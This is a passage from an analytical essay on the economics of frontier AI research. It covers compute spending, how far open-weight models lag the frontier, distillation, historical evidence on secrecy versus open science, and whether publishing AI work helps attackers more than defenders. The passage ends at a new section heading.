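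A budget of $200 million is large for a university but ordinary for a technology company. Governments have jointly paid more than that for science. Levin and Maas put the cost of building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at about $475 million a year for ten years. Several countries together could clearly afford to fund a company like Z.ai. But the figures disclosed in Hong Kong are more than a year old, and the same companies have probably spent more on their 2026 models.

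### Where OpenAI's compute went

Experiments dominate spending even more at the frontier. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents the company showed investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, or running finished models for users. Its research compute costs were $1 billion after spreading the full amount over several years. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which, added to training compute, makes about $5 billion for research and development.

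Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for every model that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period. The biggest run was for GPT-4.5. Using satellite pictures of a data centre in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The run would have cost $130 million if all the low assumptions were right, and $1.2 billion if all the high ones were. Together, the final runs cost a little under 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went on trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

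The estimate is uncertain because the investor documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. The 10% is a share of spending, and experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for results, so final runs probably accounted for more than 10% of the computation. Even if the true share is 20%, most of a frontier developer's spending goes to working out which training run to do.

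In principle, a competitor who learned OpenAI's final recipe could have repeated its 2024 runs for about $500 million, without spending the other $4.5 billion. Published research makes following cheaper in this way, but the first group to try something still pays for its own failures. The evidence that followers save this much is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that lets others do the exploring. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so it seems to have done a lot of its own exploring.

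Frontier research has since become more expensive. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that in 2026 the company committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute of all kinds, about three times its total for the year before. If research takes about the same share as in 2025, it will cost some $27 billion. Levin and Maas put the cost of the International Space Station, the most expensive object ever built, at $11 billion to $15 billion a year. Konwinski's research commons would need a larger budget than any scientific collaboration in history to keep up with OpenAI alone.

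### How many Manhattan Projects a year

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years. US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so a project on that scale would cost about $128 billion a year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the latest forecasts of capital spending from the four biggest builders of data centres:

| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | In Manhattan-scale years |
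|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 1.5–1.6 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 1.3 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.1 |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 5.6–5.8 |

The comparison exaggerates the resources behind frontier AI research in several ways. These companies build all over the world, while the 0.4% is a share of one country's economy. Their investment covers every kind of cloud service and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The four companies are also rivals, so nobody can order Meta to lend its chips to Google the way Groves could move people and materials between sites.

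Even with these caveats, the figures contradict two predictions. In 2020 Levin and Maas judged $80 billion a year to be beyond private means, but each of the four companies now plans to invest more than $128 billion by itself. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, but Levin and Maas were making a point about what private companies could afford. In 2019 Martin and Halina could imagine the whole world spending $30 billion over several decades. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is larger than that, and all of it is for AI.

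Private money is limited too, and companies may be nearing the limit. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in between July and September 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. In the same three months a year earlier, they had made $36.4 billion. Investors responded to the results by cutting almost $900 billion from the value of the four big builders. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. If investors lose patience, the argument for public money will look stronger.

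This means that a few very large companies, and not only governments, can afford frontier research, but it doesn't support the idea that many groups can. Epoch AI counted five developers at the compute frontier in late 2025.

### How far behind the open models are

A group that can't afford the frontier might still do useful work a few months behind it. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For an estimate published in May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and counted back to the last date when the frontier had not been clearly better than that model. This lag averaged four months, up from the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

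The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It then applied a generous test, counting an open model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

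Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the difference. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on its release in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release on the strict test. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so it could be level with a newer model on the generous test.

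Epoch thinks both versions probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for hacking skills, and the same lag on Epoch's own test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which few developers can have prepared for. Closed developers also withhold some of their best work. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, the frontier moved further ahead than the index could show.

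Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, come to the more dramatic conclusion that the time open models take to catch up has roughly halved with each of three recent eras. Each era began when a closed developer achieved something new, and they measure how long open models took to match the first model that did it. A version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they consider the first really dependable agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools.

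The trend covers only three eras, and the analysts chose the benchmarks partly by taste. GPT-5.2, the stronger closed model on their tests when the latest era began, kept its lead over open models for six months. The result is also compatible with Epoch's finding that the lag has grown slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first, so open developers can match each old model sooner than before and still remain as far behind the newest one. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still use Fable for their daily work.

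The lag hardly matters to many customers. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, who compared using a frontier model for routine work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. A researcher studying how models reason, or a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers, may be content with a model that is behind the frontier.

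### Who the open developers are

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, although the term "open models" suggests volunteers and universities. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that until about 2025, the open model everyone discussed was nearly always one of Meta's Llamas. Since then it has been one from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI, Google and Mistral also publish some weights, but OpenAI's and Google's open models are weaker than the ones they sell.

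Several of these companies have changed their minds about openness. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it released the model in April 2026. Alibaba has published many models in its Qwen series but offers some of the larger ones only as a service. Baidu, by contrast, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. The open-weight lag therefore depends on the decisions of perhaps a dozen companies as well as on what open research can achieve. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their next models private, the measured lag would jump even though their researchers knew as much as before.

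Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. They have had far less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### How followers make do with a tenth of the compute

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, suggests that efficiency can make up for a large gap in training compute. It scored 148.2, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's much more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many.

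Better methods explain part of this. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five months to fourteen. At that rate the compute required after *t* months is

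*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

After six months a developer would still need about 60% as much as at the start. A tenfold saving would take 27 months, or 17 if the halving time is five months. Moonshot apparently achieved this in six months. Progress may have been faster since 2023, because training models to reason gave an unusually large boost. Moonshot may also have aimed at benchmarks more than OpenAI did, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be very inaccurate. But followers seem likely to gain something from the leaders beyond the field's general progress.

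Epoch AI considers what that might be in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Followers could have better ideas. Having fewer chips forces them to use computing power efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that others now use. But companies with more chips can test more ideas, and they can hire talented people away from followers. The modern language model and the reasoning model both came from OpenAI and Google.

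Followers can also copy methods, often quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and by then the leader would have made more progress. OpenAI can also read DeepSeek's papers and apply their methods with ten times the compute.

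### Distillation and Anthropic's accusation

The method that helps followers most is distillation. DeepSeek showed how well it works by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's answers:

| Model | Active weights | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
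| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its teacher's skill at mathematics but lost more than half its score in science. Distillation evidently transfers a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. Its benefits are therefore easy to exaggerate, since a distilled model can score very well on the benchmarks its developer cared about. Averaging over patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

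In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said MiniMax alone had extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch calculates that these could have contained 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Lambert, who trains open models, thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. However, Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders have to rely largely on its own records for the count. Other evidence of distillation is weak. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

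Even if the accusation is entirely true, distillation can't be the whole explanation. A model learns to reason reliably largely by trial and error during reinforcement learning, and a follower has to build and pay for that training itself. But if distillation matters even as much as Epoch guesses, open models are cheap partly because another company paid for a frontier model and sold access to it. Open groups that are cheap to run today might have to spend much more to work at the frontier if no closed company were ahead of them.

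Followers may also find it harder to keep up. American companies are adding data centres faster than Chinese companies, which export controls cut off from the best chips. Leading developers also increasingly use their own models to speed up research. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

### What would settle the question

Better financial disclosure would answer much of the question of whether many groups can afford frontier research. Denain and Wu could study only three companies because hardly any others publish what they spend on experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to disclose more if they sell shares to the public, as MiniMax and Z.ai did. With the same figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek, researchers could compare the cost of being first with the cost of being four months behind.

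The limits on access to Mythos and Astra offer another test of whether followers have relied on the leaders' outputs. If they have, their progress should slow in the areas where those outputs are hardest to get. If they keep pace, most of their progress must come from their own research. To tell which is happening, independent evaluators would need to test the withheld models as well as the public ones, on private benchmarks that neither leaders nor followers could train for.

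The most direct evidence would be a frontier model from a group that isn't a giant company. Project Tapestry may eventually produce one, but it plans to build on another developer's weights. A fairer test would be a model trained from random weights, without using answers from closed models. The group would also have to publish its whole budget, including failed experiments, because the cost of the final run alone, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, would be little help in estimating the total.

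## Whether open research advances faster than secret research

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun accepts that a country might withhold more of its research for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but warns that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down". Nobody has measured this slowdown in AI, but economists have measured similar ones for patents, genes and laboratory mice, in cases where a restriction applied to some inventions but not to others much like them.

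### Wartime patents

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not get a patent, tell anyone about the invention or appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disobeying. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 applications during the war. In the ten most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the office kept more than half of all new applications secret at the height of the war. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

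Officials chose important inventions. Secret patents went on to collect more than one and a half times as many citations as similar ordinary ones, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look good for research. Gross instead made use of the common end date. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 was free of its order within months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, and then calculated how the difference changed over the war:

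effect = (*S*₁₉₄₅ − *O*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *O*₁₉₄₀)

Here *S* is the share of secret patents that any later patent cited, and *O* is the same share for ordinary ones.

Among firms with no government research contract, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, after that adjustment. The 1945 patents also received about 1.65 times as many citations. The shortfall in citations appeared among inventions that came three or four years later and then faded. Gross therefore thinks the orders deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't permanently suppress the original ideas. The thousands of applications that officials reviewed but left public show no such pattern.

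Firms that did have government research contracts suffered no detectable loss. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, and they had a customer for it. Secrecy may do much less harm when the people who know the secret can talk to one another, which is encouraging for anyone planning a large secret project.

The orders also blocked patents and sales, so some of the harm to other firms came from lost income. Many of the worst-hit firms stopped patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross found that large firms suffered less. But the orders achieved the secrecy Congress wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar", became noticeably more common in books only from 1945.

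### Genes and mice

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a much milder restriction. Two groups raced to sequence the human genome, or read the order of its chemical letters. The public Human Genome Project put its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, released a draft in 2001 but barred anyone from redistributing the data or using it commercially without an agreement. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and end the restriction.

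Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each of the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically promising genes early. Williams therefore also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which the project sequenced it. Knowledge about the 2003 group lagged for as long as she could track it, by an amount consistent with the permanent loss of one year's research. Across all her tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

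Academics could look at Celera's data for free, so full secrecy might have done more damage. But a closed competitor can also speed up a field by putting pressure on an open project. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003, so the company may have brought forward the sequencing of the whole genome.

Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and three co-authors studied the opposite case, in which a restriction was lifted. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in one chosen tissue. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists had needed a costly licence and had to send DuPont annual progress reports. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated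 agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. The study used "knock-out" mice, which are made with a third method, as the comparison because nothing had changed for them.

Each new kind of mouse has a founding paper, which scientists cite when they use the mouse. Among 2,171 of these papers, citations of the Onco and Cre-lox papers rose by 30% relative to the others, according to Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. The table divides this increase by whether an author, keyword or journal had appeared before in citations of the same mouse.

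| Change in citations after the agreements | New to the mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +14% (not significant) |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Newcomers and new subjects produced most of the gain. This is the best available evidence for LeCun's view that nobody can tell in advance who will know how to take an idea further. Only 130 of the mice changed status, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction. The team found no sign that interest in these mice was already growing faster before the agreements. Scientists also did not create fewer new Onco or Cre-lox mice once access was cheap, though they might have if exclusive rights had been the main reason for making them.

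All three studies support the claim that people build more on work they can get at easily. But none of them compared the progress of a secret team with that of an open field. Celera could use its own data throughout, and DuPont could use its own mice. A laboratory that hides a method could deprive everyone else of a quarter of the follow-on research and lose very little itself. The size of the effect may also differ in AI. A geneticist without a licence faced 18 months of breeding and then a possible lawsuit, while an AI researcher who suspects how a rival's method works can often try it within days.

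### The physicists' silence

Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his study because officials kept them sealed after 1945. The only evidence for nuclear research is the historical record. Some scientists chose secrecy before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it quiet. When German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, he asked colleagues in New York and Paris to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and physicists published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939. Most American physicists began to withhold their results only in 1940.

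Graphite is the strongest example of what secrecy achieved. Reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite would work, and kept the result to themselves. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was evidently less pure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project came to depend on heavy water from Norway, which was always scarce. Publishing the American result might have corrected Bothe's mistake. But German officials decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, largely because they expected it to take too long to affect the war, so better graphite might have changed little.

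Stopping publication can also reveal secret work. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched recent journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the previous autumn. But his guess was right, and an AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on one method gives its competitors a similar clue.

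Los Alamos shared information much more freely inside the laboratory than outside it, for example at weekly colloquia. Richard Feynman later described how this openness helped a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in the next three months. That is nine times the rate, but Feynman had also taken charge of the group and it had reorganised the work, so the increase can't all be credited to telling them about the bomb.

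Because scientists at Los Alamos could discuss the whole bomb, they could also reveal its design. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Most estimates of the time this saved are between one and three years. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and much of their schedule depended on finding uranium ore and building reactors. American secrecy worked best against Germany, which wasn't building a bomb, but failed to keep the design from the Soviet Union.

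### Codes and the Moon

Public-key cryptography is the clearest case of secret researchers making a discovery before open ones. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised by 1970 that this might be unnecessary. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very hard. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially Cocks's method soon afterwards. GCHQ revealed its work only in 1997.

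By then the academics' version was protecting purchases on the web. GCHQ had never made much use of its discovery, because its staff thought the method impractical on the computers of the time and a government can send keys by courier, which an online shop can't do for every customer. So the public version succeeded partly because of cheap computers and the internet. Even so, the people who would find a use for the idea were outside the agency and could not have learned of it there. LeCun goes so far as to say that if you don't talk about a breakthrough, it's as if you never thought of it.

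Cryptography also shows that research can stay secret for a long time. IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics published the same technique in 1990. That lead of about 16 years is far longer than any AI developer expects to have. A small group of specialists can evidently keep such a lead when few outsiders are working on the same problem.

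The Moon race looks like a victory for the open approach, which the 1982 Corson report on American science and Soviet spying called "security by accomplishment". The United States ran Apollo in public. The Soviet Union denied for two decades that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon, although its giant N1 Moon rocket had failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

Many things other than secrecy help explain the Soviet failure to land on the Moon. Soviet leaders approved a landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and spent less on it than the Americans did. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, died in 1966. He had quarrelled with the country's leading engine-builder over fuels, and competing design bureaus split the money. To save time and money, engineers never test-fired the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. Secrecy may have made some of this worse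 by protecting bad decisions from criticism. But Soviet engineers had worked in equal secrecy when they launched the first satellite and the first human into space, ahead of a fairly public American effort.

### How AI laboratories stopped publishing

The transformer is AI's best example of open exchange. In 2014, Yoshua Bengio's university group in Montreal published an "attention" mechanism that helped a translation program give more weight to the relevant words of a sentence. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, a design that relied almost entirely on attention. LeCun recalls that their paper had about 700 citations before they presented it at a conference. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, a year after the paper appeared, and Google released its own influential language model, BERT, a few months later.

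The idea therefore went from a university to one company and then to a competitor within four years, and each group did something new with it. Google had introduced the transformer mainly as a better way to translate. If it had kept the design secret, it might have built something like ChatGPT by itself, or it might have used the design only to improve translation. Publication was probably good for the field but less obviously good for Google, which spent much of 2023 trying to catch up with a company that had built its main product on Google's paper.

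OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and one researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

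AI progress did not visibly slow after 2023, although one might expect it to have if openness mattered as much as LeCun thinks. But other factors could easily have hidden any loss or gain from reduced publication. The companies increased their spending enormously over the same years and were still using ideas from the open period. Staff who moved between them took knowledge along, and Chinese developers began publishing more as the American ones published less.

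### From o1 to R1

A closely watched test of a secret method began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more computing power during both training and answering, but it did not publish the details of its method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full version.

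DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. In Cloutier and colleagues' broader comparison, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up, and did so with an updated version of R1.

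The method turned out to be fairly simple. For each question the model writes a group of answers. A program gives every answer a reward *r*, for instance 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in a group of four is right, its score *A* is about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training makes the steps of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. DeepSeek trained an experimental version this way, without any worked examples of reasoning, and its success rate on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also described its failed attempts at two more complicated approaches, which saved others some time.

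Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and about $30 of computing. Larger replications followed. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that as easily in September, so publication sped up the rest of the field.

The case is weaker evidence against secrecy than it first appears. DeepSeek had published its method of scoring groups of answers in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already well advanced on the same approach. OpenAI had also made public that the approach worked, and distillation may have helped DeepSeek. Most importantly, OpenAI announced a much stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. Secrecy gave OpenAI a few months' lead, which may be enough for a company that can use that time to build its next model.

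### Reading for free

Closed laboratories can read everything DeepSeek publishes, so any one company will struggle to justify openness, even if all of them would benefit from it. Suppose six equally strong laboratories each have one good idea. Publishing an idea gives each of the other five a benefit of 2 and reduces its owner's advantage by 5. Each laboratory has a net gain of 5 if everyone publishes and gains nothing if nobody does. But a laboratory that reads the other five ideas and hides its own gains 10, and withholding its idea avoids the loss of 5 whatever the others do, so each has a reason to stop publishing.

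More generally, with *n* laboratories, a benefit *b* to each reader and a cost *c* to the publisher, openness is good for the group and bad for the individual whenever

(*n* − 1)*b* > *c* > 0

The loss from publishing, *c*, varies by company and is large for one in front. A company that is behind has little lead to lose and may gain customers, recruits and attention, so its *c* can be negative. This fits the fact that Meta, and later DeepSeek, published model weights while trying to catch up with OpenAI, as the leaders became more secretive.

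It also means that the closed laboratories' lead is weak evidence about whether secrecy makes research faster. Companies that get ahead have a reason to become secretive, and they also have far more chips. Simply comparing open and closed developers would make the mistake that Gross avoided in his study of patents.

Gross also points out that firms may all make slower progress when they cannot see each other's research, but an established firm can go on earning money from its existing products. The leading AI companies could therefore prefer that nobody publish, even if everyone's models were worse as a result. A national programme would have less reason to accept this, because its secrecy would not bind the foreign laboratories it was racing.

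Closed laboratories would eventually suffer too if little new research were published. But universities, Chinese companies and firms such as Nvidia still publish a great deal, and the leading laboratories would not notice much of a shortage until all of these had stopped. By then, no single leader could restore the supply by publishing again.

### When chips do the research

One argument for openness is that many more AI researchers work outside any one laboratory than inside it. That advantage would shrink if AI systems did most of the research, because a laboratory with enough chips could run as many of those systems as it wanted.

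Anthropic has published the most specific claim that AI is leading a growing share of a company's AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't check the figure, and the tasks Claude leads don't necessarily produce discoveries.

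A simple limit helps to put the number in proportion. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, the most that research as a whole can speed up is

1 / (1 − *f*)

If the shares correspond to working time, an *f* of 0.26 gives a multiplier of about 1.35, while 0.9 would give 10. Even taken at face value, the August figure would not let one company outweigh everyone else, but a few more increases of the same size might.

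Compute would then matter more than headcount. If a laboratory employed 2% of the world's AI researchers and owned 15% of the chips suitable for AI, its share of the world's research labour could rise from 2% towards 15% as agents replaced people. Secrets would also become easier to keep. LeCun expects ideas to escape because engineers change jobs, but an AI agent can't resign and join a competitor. Someone could steal its weights, but that is a crime, and the open field couldn't rely on it the way it relies on engineers changing jobs.

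A thousand agents may not equal a thousand scientists. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they are likely to overlook the same things, a failure that outside criticism is supposed to prevent. Running more agents also leaves less computing power to test what they propose. LeCun thinks AI will long remain like a doctoral student whose supervisor chooses the topic. If he is right, good questions will still have to come from people, most of whom will work outside the lab running the agents.

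Outsiders will have agents too, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A university could soon run an assistant about as capable as the one Anthropic used a little earlier. But it would run fewer copies, and closed developers may keep their best research systems for themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos's hacking abilities. Automation also weakens the argument from many minds less if LeCun is right that AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, because variety among researchers would then matter more than the number of copies.

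### Experiments nobody has run

DeepMind's embargo would make a good natural experiment if the company disclosed which papers it had held back and for how long. Economists could compare those papers with similar ones that were published immediately, much as Williams compared genes released a year apart. The comparison would be more reliable if DeepMind chose the length of each delay at random. It would show how much the delays hurt other people's research, but not how much DeepMind gained from them.

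To find out how often secret research makes a discovery first, laboratories could deposit sealed, dated descriptions of their methods with an independent archive, to be opened after three years. Historians could then count how many of the methods outsiders had found in the meantime, and how quickly. GCHQ's 1997 disclosure allowed this comparison for one discovery, 24 years after Cocks made it. Current disputes about who had an idea first rely mostly on rumour and on what former employees choose to say.

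AI agents allow a more direct test than history does. Researchers could give twenty groups of identical agents the same number of chips and the same unsolved problem, then let ten of the groups read one another's results and keep the other ten isolated. In a third arrangement, one group could read every other group's results and share none of its own. Researchers could repeat this trial with more chips for that group to measure how much extra compute offsets its loss if the other groups stop sharing in response.

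## Whether publishing AI work helps attackers more than defenders

Even if open research is faster, publishing it could do more harm than good if it helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers here are people who would use AI to break into computers, commit fraud or make weapons, and defenders are the people trying to stop them or limit the damage. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to compare the help that publication gives each side. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents, unemployment and the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

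### What decides who benefits

Publishing helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, because if everyone in the field used it, nobody would hold anything back. They want researchers to ask what policy the whole field should follow.

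Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without years of further work and a large budget. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Even defensive research can help attackers, since a forger who knows how a detector works can learn to avoid it.

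The same considerations apply to defenders, but defenders also need a remedy. How much they gain depends on how many people start looking for one after publication, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it.

### Software flaws and master keys

People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately and publish the details later. Shevlane and Dafoe think such disclosure often favours defenders. Programmers can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

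AI researchers borrowed the practice of delayed disclosure from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University computer scientists who copied the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published its code partly because the team thought defenders needed to study the threat.

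In other fields, publishing a weakness can leave defenders with no affordable remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design can help someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter against one.

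Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because much of it exploits human habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. Nobody can patch the habit of recognising colleagues by their voices, and software that checked every call for fakes would involve surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

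They were writing when fake text and voices were the main worry. Today's models can also attack computers, whose owners can patch the flaws a model finds. A published flaw gives attackers one way in, which a patch closes, but published weights give them a tool that can keep looking for flaws after each patch.

### A training method and a set of weights

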